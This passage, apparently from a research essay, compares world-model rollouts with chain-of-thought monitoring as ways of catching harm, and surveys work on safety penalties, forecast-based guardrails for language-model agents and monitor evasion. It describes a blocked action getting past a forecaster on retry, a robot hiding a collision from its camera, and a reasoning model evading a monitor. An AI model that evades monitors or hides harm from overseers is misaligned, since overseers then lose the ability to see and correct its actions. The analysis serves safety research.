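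The experiments used simulated hopper, cheetah, ant and humanoid robots. With a larger C, the robots committed substantially fewer real safety violations during training but learned the task more slowly. This is the closest published evidence on the effect of raising λ, and it counts against the idea that a heavier penalty merely hides the harm.

However, the conditions favoured the method. Rollouts were only ten steps long, and a fixed rule identified falls, so there was no learned score to exploit. The model was retrained every 250 steps on data that included each real fall. The results count only real falls, so they don't show how many of those the model had failed to predict.

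Adding to the cost does not always reduce harm. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) studies agents whose learned cost estimates are too low. Its method adds an extra cost that depends on a memory of past experience. In a test that replaced this extra cost with a constant, the agents violated the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. One likely reason is that a constant raises every estimate by the same amount, without singling out the ones that are too low.

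### An agent with almost no real collisions

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) has the best results for training on predicted costs. Its agent extends DreamerV3 with a cost predictor, which is trained on recorded costs along with the rest of the world model. One version plans at every step. It samples action sequences, predicts their costs and rewards, and picks the sequence with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. If too few are within the limit, it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. Another version trains a policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, with a penalty on predicted cost. As in DreamerV3, training the policy doesn't change the world model, so the penalty trains only the policy.

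The tests took place in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. On five tasks where the robot had only camera images, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent of the same kind, and incurred 94.3% less cost, the measure of harm. Huang and colleagues measured cost in the environment, not in the world model. It fell nearly to zero, whereas it would have stayed high if the agent had learned to prefer plans whose harm the model fails to predict.

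This is good evidence that the failure is avoidable, at least where the simulator reports every collision and the world model keeps learning from those reports. It is weaker evidence for tasks in which harmful plans earn more reward. On two of the tasks, the agent earned as much reward as the ordinary DreamerV3, which optimizes reward alone. Safe plans there were about as rewarding as harmful ones, so the planner had little to gain from a harmful plan that the world model wrongly predicted to be safe.

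Two versions of SafeDreamer automatically adjust the weight of the penalty for harm. The version that combines the penalty with planning bases the weight on harm recorded in real episodes, while the version with a trained policy bases it on predicted harm. If the world model fails to predict some kind of collision, predicted harm stays low, and the trained-policy version's weight can fall to zero while the robot keeps hitting things. In the planning version, real collisions would raise the weight, but a higher weight has no effect on harm that is missing from the forecast. Both versions rely on retraining the world model to correct the error.

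Changing the size of the internal state or the image-reconstruction loss greatly affected how far the agent could reduce harm. Huang and colleagues conclude that the world model has to predict the safety-related parts of a state accurately. In their tests, even a planner that used the true simulator as its model had trouble avoiding harm among moving obstacles, because it planned only a limited number of steps ahead and had no estimate of the harm after that.

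### Training with less contact with reality

Forecasts of harm can be too low even before the agent learns to exploit them. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares two ways of estimating the harm a plan would cause. The first, adding up predicted harm over a short horizon, gave estimates that were too low early in training because the data contained few harmful events. Agents learned the task faster with these estimates because the limit on harm seldom restricted them. The second also included a long-run estimate, which started high because the early policy really was unsafe, and the agent explored little until that estimate fell.

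A new agent may therefore predict too little harm for harmful plans in general, so a limit on predicted harm protects least at the start, when the agent behaves worst. Real experience usually corrects this, but some newer systems get less of it during training. *SafeDojo* (2026) improves robot policies entirely inside a video world model, with a separate penalty for unsafe behaviour. No real robot breaks anything during training, and the paper reports more successful tasks and lower safety risks. But training this way also produces no records of real accidents. The paper also notes that errors build up over long rollouts, because the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones.

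In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), a team of agents likewise learns only from imagined cost, although the limit applies to real cost. The paper proves an exact formula for the difference between the two. In simplified notation, for a policy that runs for H steps,

real cost − imagined cost = Σₜ γᵗ E[ (c − ĉ) + γ(V_real − V_model) ],

where t runs from 0 to H − 1. The term c − ĉ is the error in the predicted cost of the current step. The two V terms are both the world model's own estimates of the remaining cost. V_real averages them over the states that really come next, and V_model over the states that the model expects.

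On the warehouse route behind the shelving, the model predicts no further cost in any state, so both V terms are zero. The entire gap then comes from c − ĉ when the robot hits the worker. The expectation is over states that the real system visits, so engineers cannot measure the gap without running the policy in reality.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this sum, so a model that is unbiased overall might show almost no gap for a policy chosen at random. Training, however, favors policies with low imagined cost, and therefore policies whose cost the model underestimates. The formula holds for any policy and does not predict how strong this effect will be.

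### Forecasts as a check on language-model agents

Language-model agents now operate computers, and several research groups have added a forecast to the agents' decisions. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model serves as the world model. It predicts a proposed action's effects, both immediately and later in the task, and checks them against a written safety policy. If the risk is too high, the agent has to revise the action or its plan. The paper reports better safety with predictors of various sizes. It also concludes, from an analysis of failures, that the guardrail is limited by the quality of the predictor's reasoning and of the written policy.

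*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a related system called JANUS, which trains the forecaster together with the judge that reads its forecasts. JANUS rewards forecasts that help the judge reach its verdict. This also puts training pressure on the forecasts, but if the judge has to match correct verdicts, the pressure favours forecasts that reveal harm.

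Zhao and colleagues tested how much such forecasts help, using four language models as agents under three conditions. The agent either had no forecasts, could ask for one as advice, or had to pass a check that blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high. A blocked agent proposed another action, and the check assessed that one too. In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and forecaster.

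One environment was digital office work with rules on access and private data, scored for safety from 0 to 100. The other was a set of simulated household tasks, and the table gives the percentage of these that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Digital safety score: none / optional / binding | Household tasks completed safely: none / optional / binding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
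| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

On digital tasks, the binding check raised the safety score of all four agents. It lowered task completion by about 8 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and about 5 for GPT-5.6-Terra, and by little or nothing for the other two. On household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash completed more tasks safely with the check.

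Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts three times, and its digital safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8. The gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen and GLM are much larger than that 2-point range, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for the optional forecast, yet its result was 5.5 points lower than when no forecast was available, so changes of that size can occur without the agent reading a forecast.

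With the binding check, the share of GPT-5.6-Terra's household actions that failed rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. Failure here means that the simulator could not carry out the action, for instance because a precondition was missing, not that it was harmful. An average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with the binding check, a sixfold increase. Household tasks took about three times as many.

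The binding check raised Qwen's score by 8.3 points when Qwen did its own forecasting, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash did the forecasting and 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

Optional forecasts often changed what the agents did without making it safer. In the digital tasks, agents changed their next action about nine times out of ten after reading a forecast, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action was at most 20%. In three of the digital cases that Zhao and colleagues examined by hand, agents took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of a decision they had already made. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

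Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict the risk of recorded actions, up to six actions ahead. Many models were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions, and several missed more when predicting beyond the first step. High accuracy means little when harm is rare. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a forecaster that never warns is right 95% of the time.

### Why corrupted forecasts still seemed to work

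Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts to find out whether the agents used their content. When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's digital safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Four of the five kinds of tampering, including this one, left the verdict of "risky" or "not risky" in place, so the check kept blocking the same kinds of action. Qwen could therefore do without the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that it could do without the forecast as a whole. Gemini did need the explanation, since both its safety and its task completion fell when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled.

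The fifth kind of tampering reversed the check's verdict, so it blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini reached a perfect safety score with a task completion of 4.7. An agent that can do almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score needs to be read together with task completion.

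In another variant, the check first ran each action in a copy of the environment and used the real outcome instead of a forecast. Gemini's safety score was 82.4 with this check and 72.2 with ordinary forecasts, but the change made no real difference for Qwen or GLM. All three agents still committed violations when the check used real outcomes, so better one-step forecasts alone would not have prevented those violations.

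### A blocked action that passed on a later try

Zhao and colleagues kept the agents' weights fixed, so their results cannot show whether training against the check would teach an agent to propose actions whose forecasts look harmless. Even without training, a check that allows new attempts can produce a similar outcome by selecting for such actions, as one of the household cases illustrates.

The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it. The agent then proposed the pour again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output described the strip as still live. The check allowed the action, and the agent failed both the safety test and the task.

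Suppose a forecaster overlooks a danger 10% of the time, independently at each attempt. An agent that proposes the action up to five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of getting it through. The agent only has to keep proposing the action that completes the task, without intending this outcome or learning anything. The single case does not show how often this happens, and a forecaster that gives consistent verdicts would make it less likely.

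### How to test the question directly

A direct test requires knowing the true harm of every plan, so in practice it has to be run in a simulator. Huang and colleagues have released SafeDreamer's code and more than 80 trained checkpoints, which provide much of what the test needs. The tasks would have to include harmful plans that earn more reward than any safe one, and obstacles that sometimes don't appear in the robot's camera images. Without these, a good result would be little evidence about the cases that matter.

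The researchers would vary three things:

- the penalty weight λ, from 0 to well above the level at which predicted harm outweighs any reward;
- the search budget, for example 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate plans;
- what the world model learns from, which could be nothing (a frozen model), real outcomes only, or real outcomes together with the gradient of the penalty.

For each combination, the planner chooses a plan a. The researchers record the predicted harm Ĥ(a), carry out the plan in the simulator and record the real harm H(a). They do the same for randomly chosen plans. If the average of H − Ĥ is larger for the planner's plans than for the random ones, the planner is favoring plans whose harm is underestimated. If the difference grows with λ and the search budget, the penalty is contributing to it.

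The experiment should report both the real harm and the share of it that the rollouts show, because the size of the gap alone could mislead. In the earlier example with 100 safe and 100 harmful plans, the penalty cut the chance of harm from 50% to about 2%, but the chance of harm that the rollout does not show rose from 1% to about 2%. The gap doubled even though people were far safer. The rollouts also became less useful to an inspector, because they showed 98% of the harm before the penalty and none of it afterward.

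A separate measurement would show whether the forecasts themselves had changed. Before training, the researchers hold out several thousand plans whose harm they know. Afterwards, they have the world model predict the harm of the same plans. If it predicts less harm at higher values of λ, and only when the penalty's gradient reaches the model, training has taught it to understate harm, which would be the counterpart of obfuscation in a reasoning model. If the forecasts also get worse in the model that learns only from real outcomes, the likely cause is that a cautious agent collects too few records of accidents.

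Distinguishing a missed-harm rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 plans per setting by the usual statistical standards. Testing every combination of five penalty weights, four search budgets and three kinds of world model would take nearly 70,000 simulated runs.

The equivalent experiment for language-model agents would use reinforcement learning to train an agent to complete tasks while passing a binding check like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study. A separate evaluator, not used in training, would count the real violations. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model's verdict on a system is more useful when the two are more independent. If the check blocked fewer and fewer actions during training while the evaluator's count stayed the same, the agent would have learned to get past the forecaster without becoming safer.

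## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Researchers can check predicted harm against real harm by observing what happens after the forecast. A chain of thought is harder to check because it mostly describes why the model gives its answer, and no instrument records the true reasons.

### Comparing the trace with what happened

A world action model is a robot policy that predicts the robot's next actions together with a short video of what the robot's camera will record. *GreenWAM* (2026) compares these videos with what the camera later recorded, across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In scenes that resembled the training data, success depended little on the accuracy of the video, except in the 6% of episodes with the largest errors. In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate videos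 and 27% of those with the least accurate.

A review of 20 randomly drawn failures in each setting comes close to measuring how often the forecast shows a bad outcome. In the familiar scenes, 19 of the 20 videos correctly showed the failure, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order, and the policy proceeded anyway. Someone who watched those videos could have stopped the robot. In the changed scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from errors in how the policy perceived the scene. In those cases, either the video didn't match what happened, or it correctly showed the robot grasping the wrong object.

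These were failed tasks that put nobody at risk. The policy had also learned from demonstrations, so there was no search choosing plans because their forecasts looked good, and no penalty on its videos. Adding either such a search or such a penalty would probably lower the figure of 19 out of 20.

Generated frames contain visual flaws, so a difference between two images need not mean that anything went wrong. In *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, Qin, Tan and Wang (2026) therefore trained a verifier to recognise the differences that matter. For some of its training data, they ran the same planned actions twice from the same simulator state, once normally and once with a disturbance, and labelled the moments when the disturbed run had gone off course. For the rest, they labelled whole episodes as successes or failures. The verifier separated failed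 from successful episodes almost perfectly, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it learned what a failure is from those labels, and nothing in them would obviously make it react to a harm that leaves the task successful.

A chain of thought can't be directly compared with the model's real process, because, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, nobody can interpret the network's internal computation well enough. Developers can still check some statements in the text. If a model writes that its program will pass every test, they can run the tests, but the reasons it gives are harder to check.

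Researchers can test a reasoning model's reasons for its answers by changing one fact in the prompt and counting how often the answer changes, but this doesn't settle why the model gave any particular answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model picks its words partly at random, so even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter the text that follows and flip the answer by chance. An engineer can check a single world-model rollout against the actual outcome, whereas claims about a reasoning model's motives hold only for large batches of answers.

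### Two errors after a round of retraining

Checking a forecast reveals an error only if the relevant outcome was recorded. The warehouse robot's world model predicts 12 points for a route through the loading bay, but the door is locked, and the robot turns back and earns 1. A record of rewards is enough to reveal that error. On the route behind the shelving, the robot earns the predicted 9 points but hits a worker, which the model did not predict, and only a record of the collision would reveal the error.

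Suppose the designers retrain the model after each delivery, and each new prediction is the average of the old prediction and the new record. A predicted collision subtracts 5 points, and the only alternative is always the long, safe route, which scores 7.

| Error | Prediction before | Record | Prediction after | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated reward | Reward 12, no harm | Reward 1, no harm | Reward 6.5, no harm | Long route |
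| Missed harm that nobody reports | Reward 9, no harm | Reward 9, no harm | Reward 9, no harm | Behind the shelving again |
| Missed harm that someone reports | Reward 9, no harm | Reward 9, one collision | Reward 9, 50% chance of collision; score 6.5 | Long route |

Retraining corrects the overrated reward because the agent loses points when it acts on it, and the agent already measures points. The missed harm doesn't lower the agent's score, so it enters the record only if a sensor or a person observes the collision and someone labels it as harm. Without both steps, the retrained model makes the same forecast with more data behind it.

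Extra data can even weaken a safeguard. The uncertainty penalty that Ma and colleagues tested, κ/√n, shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. After 100 unreported collisions, the penalty is a tenth of what it was after the first, so the agent becomes less cautious about a route where it keeps hitting people.

The two kinds of error overlap in practice. A robot that hits someone may also drop the crate or lose time, in which case the harm does lower its reward. In SafeDreamer's simulated tasks, where the software reports every collision, each missed harm belongs in the third row of the table. Even after one overrated reward is corrected, the planner may move on to the next plan that the model overrates.

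Retraining on an agent's own experience usually removes optimistic errors, because the agent acts on them and gets worse results than predicted. It tends not to remove pessimistic errors, because the agent avoids the plans they concern. But if the world model misses a harm and nobody reports it, that optimistic error survives retraining. The comparison with reasoning models holds well here, because ordinary training also rewards a model that cheats without saying so and does nothing to discourage the cheating. In both cases, someone has to discover the harm by other means before it can be corrected.

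### Agents that act without a forecast

When a planner searches at run time, its rollouts determine what it does. If an engineer changes a plan's predicted score enough, the planner picks another plan. A policy trained in imagination, like DreamerV3's, chooses actions without rollouts. An engineer can still use the world model to predict what the policy's next action would lead to, but the policy doesn't use that prediction to choose the action.

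In robotics, the compute needed to generate video pushes developers in this direction. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot has to generate the video at all. It compared trained versions of the same system that differed in when they used video prediction.

| Version | Average success on RoboTwin tasks |
|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, acts without generating any | 91.8% |
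| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8% |

Training the model to predict the future helped, but having it generate a prediction before acting did not. The version that generated no video at run time took 190 milliseconds per decision, less than a quarter of the time taken by existing systems that generate a prediction first.

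That result holds for conditions similar to the training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared a system that generated a forecast of the future with one that skipped this step. On standard tasks, the two systems succeeded 97.75% and 96.85% of the time, respectively. When the researchers changed things like the camera angle, the lighting or the robot's starting position, the rates fell to 67.72% and 53.75%. So the forecast seems to matter for the action, at least in unfamiliar scenes.

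However, almost all of the benefit comes from internal activations that exist before the system has produced a picture anyone could read. These systems generate video by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in ten passes. Zhou and colleagues stopped the process after the first pass, when the video network had received only noise in place of the future frames, and gave the action network its internal activations. The other nine passes, which turn the noise into a picture, added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four tests, and in one test they never helped. A system built on this finding took 75 milliseconds for each group of actions, compared with 287 for one that finished the picture.

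Whether robots benefit from generating visual forecasts at run time isn't settled. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a 7.8% gain from them on simulated kitchen tasks, and *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) finds that the useful part of the forecast varies with the stage of the task. But other designs don't generate the picture, including *iWAM* (2026), whose policy reads the video network's activations after one pass. If a robot acts on such activations, an inspector who runs the remaining passes sees a picture that the action did not need. Penalizing that picture would resemble penalizing reasoning text that has no influence on the answer. Training could remove the penalized content from the picture with little effect on the robot's performance.

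Some agents may plan without a separate world model. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes an agent that had no such model, yet solved considerably more levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when given extra computing time before its first move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, whatever method it uses. Such an agent could weigh a harmful plan without leaving a rollout to inspect. In that respect, it would resemble a reasoning model that does all its thinking inside the network.

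### When the answer requires the reasoning

The best argument for monitoring chains of thought is that a model cannot always do its thinking inside the network. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in a July 2025 paper and restated it in a later one. On an easy question, the model may write the text to justify an answer it already has. On a hard enough question, it uses the text as working memory, so a monitor can read part of the computation. They argue that in earlier demonstrations where models concealed what had influenced them, the models had not needed the text.

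Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard tasks. It graded them for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The five models they tested scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. These models had no reason to evade anyone, and Emmons and colleagues say that the method isn't a substitute for testing evasive models.

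A chain of steps can also have high coverage, and be complete enough to follow, while something it doesn't mention changes the outcome. Bürger and colleagues, replying in October 2026, designed their experiments around this problem. They replace the distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four increasingly strict levels. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

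| Level | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The diagnosis is easy, and the text may justify an answer the model already had |
| 1 | The model needs the text to reach the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one step at the end |
| 2 | The model needs the text to process the property that the monitor looks for | Age subtly biases the written reasoning and cannot act separately from it |
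| 3.m | Processing that property takes at least m consecutive steps devoted mainly to it | The model has to spend m tokens in a row mainly on the patient's age |

To measure how much a fact influenced the model's answers, Bürger and colleagues removed it from the prompt and compared the results over a thousand or more attempts. Suppose a model finds the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the prompt states the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then at least a fifth of its correct answers depend on that fact, since (50 − 40)/50 is 20%. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 5% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 5/20, or 0.25. For Level 1, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, so its reasoning in those cases could not just be a justification of an answer it already had.

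The clearest failures came when the model Qwen3-8B sorted thyroid cases into ten conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either. A second language model judged whether the reasoning used them, and it agreed with human labels about 95% of the time on this data.

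Bürger and colleagues ran a further experiment to test for Level 2. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact in the prompt and cut it off where the model had settled on an answer. They then put the fact back into the prompt, kept the network's stored state for the reasoning unchanged and asked for the answer. If the model could take the fact into account only at the end, the fact's full effect should have appeared. Only about 7% of the effect appeared for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore ran through the reasoning, although the text didn't show it.

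This refutes the simple rule that necessary reasoning is monitorable. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour, because the facts were harmless, the largest model had 31 billion parameters and the Level 2 test covered only two attributes. It is also consistent with Emmons's successful tests, which Bürger and colleagues think very likely reached Level 3.m. They expect monitoring to work at that level if m is large enough, training hasn't acted on the text and the model has little control over what it writes. By their account, an elaborate scheme to cheat on a programming task could reach that level. If the model needs its reasoning to understand the task but then just writes the expected test results into the program, the cheating is only at Level 1.

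A searching planner meets the first requirement by design, since it cannot choose without rollouts. The patient's sex went unmentioned but influenced the diagnosis, so information about it existed somewhere in the network, and better tools for reading the inside of a network could help find it. But the robot missed the harm to the worker behind the shelving because its internal state no longer included the worker, who therefore had no influence on its choice. To fix that, the robot needs another sensor or better data.

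### Who writes the trace

Engineers can test a separately trained world model on its own by feeding it actions from any policy. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) does this by running several policies both in a robot world model and in reality, then measuring how well the two sets of success rates correlate. The same procedure would work for rates of harm. Engineers can't test a reasoning model's written reasoning separately in this way, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

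Many newer robot systems are more like the reasoning model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes some systems with a separate world model and policy, and others in which one network outputs both video and actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes four ways of combining video and action. The order in which a system produces video and actions affects what a penalty would do.

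A conventional planner starts from an action and predicts the result, so the prediction can be wrong while the action stays the same. In one of the four designs, the system first generates a video of the task being done, and a second network then works out the actions needed to produce that result. Penalizing harmful videos should help here, because the actions follow from the video. The penalty fails if the second network picks actions whose real effects differ from the video. When one network produces the video and the actions together, the penalty may change only the video, as in the earlier clear-floor example.

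Sharing weights may not even be the best choice for performance. In *GreenWAM*, giving the actions their own copy of the network's weights raised average success by 3.3%.

### What would count as hiding

A search that starts from scratch at every decision has no memory of the errors it exploited before. If it exploits the same error again, it does so because the world model still contains that error. A trained policy stores the exploit in its weights. The Doom controller, for example, repeated the movements it had learned in the simulation when it played the real game, where they had no effect on the monsters.

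Engineers can tell a search from a learned policy by replacing the world model with a corrected one. The search stops using the error at its next decision, while the policy continues until someone retrains it. A second model trained on the same data is a weaker test, since both may have the same gaps. Averaging several networks did not stop the ball from passing through the cup. Persistence makes the policy's exploit more dangerous, but it isn't evidence of intent, because training may have favoured the behaviour without the policy containing any information about the harm.

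A system hides a harm only if it has information about the harm and keeps it out of the trace because of what a reader would do about it. Korbak and colleagues mention that a model might stop writing revealing text because it becomes aware that someone is monitoring its reasoning, or because a length penalty makes it skip steps. The resulting text could be identical, but only the first case would involve intent.

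One obvious test, switching off the monitoring to see whether the behaviour changes, isn't enough, as the warehouse planner shows. The planner takes the short route with the visible collision when there is no penalty, but gives up a point of predicted reward to go behind the shelving when there is one. Although this looks like sacrificing reward to avoid detection, the planner does exactly the same thing if the worker behind the shelf goes home, because nothing in its state depends on that worker.

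The route on which the robot turns the camera to the wall is different. The world model must represent the worker on the walkway to predict that the camera would otherwise show a collision. If the walkway is empty, turning the camera only wastes time, so the planner doesn't do it. The robot therefore turns the camera when there is a harm to conceal, and does so because the picture would lower its score. It is fair to call this "hiding", even if the planner only maximises a number.

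To show that a learned policy hides harm, researchers would need evidence from both its behaviour and its network's internal state. They would first look for cases where the internal state contains information about the harm but the rollout shows none. They would then alter that information and see whether the policy stops choosing the concealing action. Finally, they would keep the harm the same and change only whether anyone reads or penalises the rollout. A policy would be hiding harm in the sense defined here if it concealed the harm only when its internal state contained that information and someone read or penalised the rollout.

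Reasoning models have come closer to meeting this standard, though unevenly. Bürger and colleagues leave open whether the fact subtly biases the reasoning, the model uses it implicitly, or the model reasons about it internally without writing this down. Even the third explanation would not show that the omission had anything to do with a reader. OpenAI has more direct evidence that a reader's presence can change the trace, because GPT-6 Astra occasionally evaded a monitor after simply learning that the monitor would read its reasoning. No comparable result seems to exist for an agent that plans with a world model.

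## Which countermeasures carry over

Researchers working on planners have tried to keep the planner away from the world model's errors, or to correct those errors. Researchers working on reasoning models have tried to keep the trace accurate by leaving it out of training. Neither group was trying to prevent missed harm. The warehouse example provides two tests of these remedies. In the aisle behind the shelving, the world model has lost track of the worker. On the walkway, the robot can turn the camera to the wall.

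### Charging the planner for uncertainty

In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, so nothing corrects a plan that exploits the model until the agent is in use. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed replacing the predicted reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates how wrong the model is about that state and action. (Here λ weights uncertainty, not predicted harm.) If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy can score higher under this formula than it would in reality.

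The λ in the proof is γ·r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. With rewards of at most 1 and γ at 0.99, λ is 99. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at some step, the agent loses 0.99 points, nearly the most it could earn at that step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand. They also have no u that provably bounds the error, so they train an ensemble whose members each predict a spread of outcomes and use the largest spread as u.

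The penalty still worked well. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was running at a 30-degree angle. Much the same algorithm scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, which was higher than the score of the best recorded run. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets and cut it from 56.0 to 23.7 on the other.

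*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead. Four networks predict the next state, and if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a halt state where the agent receives a negative reward at every subsequent step. Real performance stayed stable with this cutoff, whereas without it the performance of three of the four simulated robots could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. The policy's value in this pessimistic model also never rose far above its real value.

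In the warehouse, an uncertainty penalty can steer the robot away from a worker who appears in no rollout, which a heavier penalty on predicted harm cannot do. The route behind the shelving has a predicted reward of 9 and no predicted harm, so a heavier harm penalty doesn't change its score. If the model's predictions for that route are uncertain, a 3-point uncertainty penalty lowers its score to 6, and the robot takes the long route, which scores 7.

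But suppose the recordings include hundreds of trips down that aisle, and the sensors never detected anyone. All the networks predict a clear floor, the penalty is close to zero, and the robot goes behind the shelving. An ensemble removes only errors that its members do not share, as the ball that passed through the cup showed. The usual penalty measures uncertainty caused by limited data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. Here the model has plenty of data but lacks a sensor. Neither proof covers this case, because both assume the reward depends on a state the agent can observe.

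Even when the networks in an ensemble disagree, they may disagree too little. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the MOPO penalty for real robots, basing it on disagreement within an ensemble. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the released code and model, along with models rebuilt from the published descriptions. The disagreement was higher where the errors were larger, but it understated their size, even one step ahead. It also did not grow with the length of the forecast as the errors did, because the released code feeds every network the ensemble's average prediction.

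If the disagreement understated the true error by the same factor at every step, it would do little damage, because engineers could raise λ to compensate. An understatement that grows with forecast length is harder to fix, because no single λ suits both a first step where the true error is twice the disagreement and a twentieth where it is ten times. Letting each network continue from its own predictions partly fixed this. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each forecast length made it cover ordinary errors but not the larger ones, which matter most for safety.

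Using an ensemble doesn't guarantee careful behaviour either. In a navigation task in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), 36% to 40% of episodes ended in a collision when the agent used an ensemble, compared with 10% to 20% for three other kinds of model. Two of those three had larger prediction errors than the ensemble, so average accuracy was again a poor guide to safety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an uncertainty penalty.

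### Short rollouts and known errors

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues trained policies on short rollouts started from recorded real states, because errors build up along a rollout. Yu and colleagues built MOPO on this method.

Starting short rollouts from recorded states also limits what they miss. Suppose a collision lies 12 steps into a route and rollouts last 5 steps. A rollout from the start of the route will miss the collision, but one that starts from a state recorded shortly before the collision will show it, and training can use both. A planner that searches at run time always starts from where the robot is now, so shortening its rollouts makes it miss later harm unless it adds an estimate of what comes afterwards. Short rollouts don't help in either case behind the shelving, where the model gets the first relevant step wrong.

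*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces CMAX, a method that keeps the robot away from the model's errors without correcting them. When an action has a different result from the one the model predicted, CMAX raises the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states, which is at least the highest possible cost of a path through all of them. The planner then looks for a path that avoids it. In large state spaces, the higher cost also applies to the same action in states within a set distance.

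In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a dumbbell that its model treated as light. When the arm could not lift it over an obstacle, CMAX marked the lifting actions as unreliable and found a route behind the obstacle. In a simulated pushing task with obstacles missing from the model, CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. Two methods that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10 trials. A planner with an accurate model succeeded in 17. CMAX's advantage depends on the model being mostly right. On a grid where 80% of the cells were icy and the model contained no ice, a method that ignored the model needed about a third as many steps as CMAX.

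CMAX is unexpectedly useful against missed harm because it responds to any difference between prediction and observation, whether or not anyone has labelled it as harm. If the model predicted a clear floor and the robot's sensors register a jolt, the planner will avoid that spot next time. It would react the same way if a worker unexpectedly came into view two metres away, before anyone was hurt. However, the robot has to carry out the action once to discover the error, which is acceptable when the error involves a dumbbell but not when it involves a person. CMAX would also never mark the walkway route if the cost depends on what the camera shows, because the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a wall.

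### People as judges of physics

Someone who cannot drive a forklift can still see that a crate should not pass through a shelf. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use this kind of judgement to repair the world model itself. A person compares two imagined rollouts and picks the more realistic one. The model learns from the choice through the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))),

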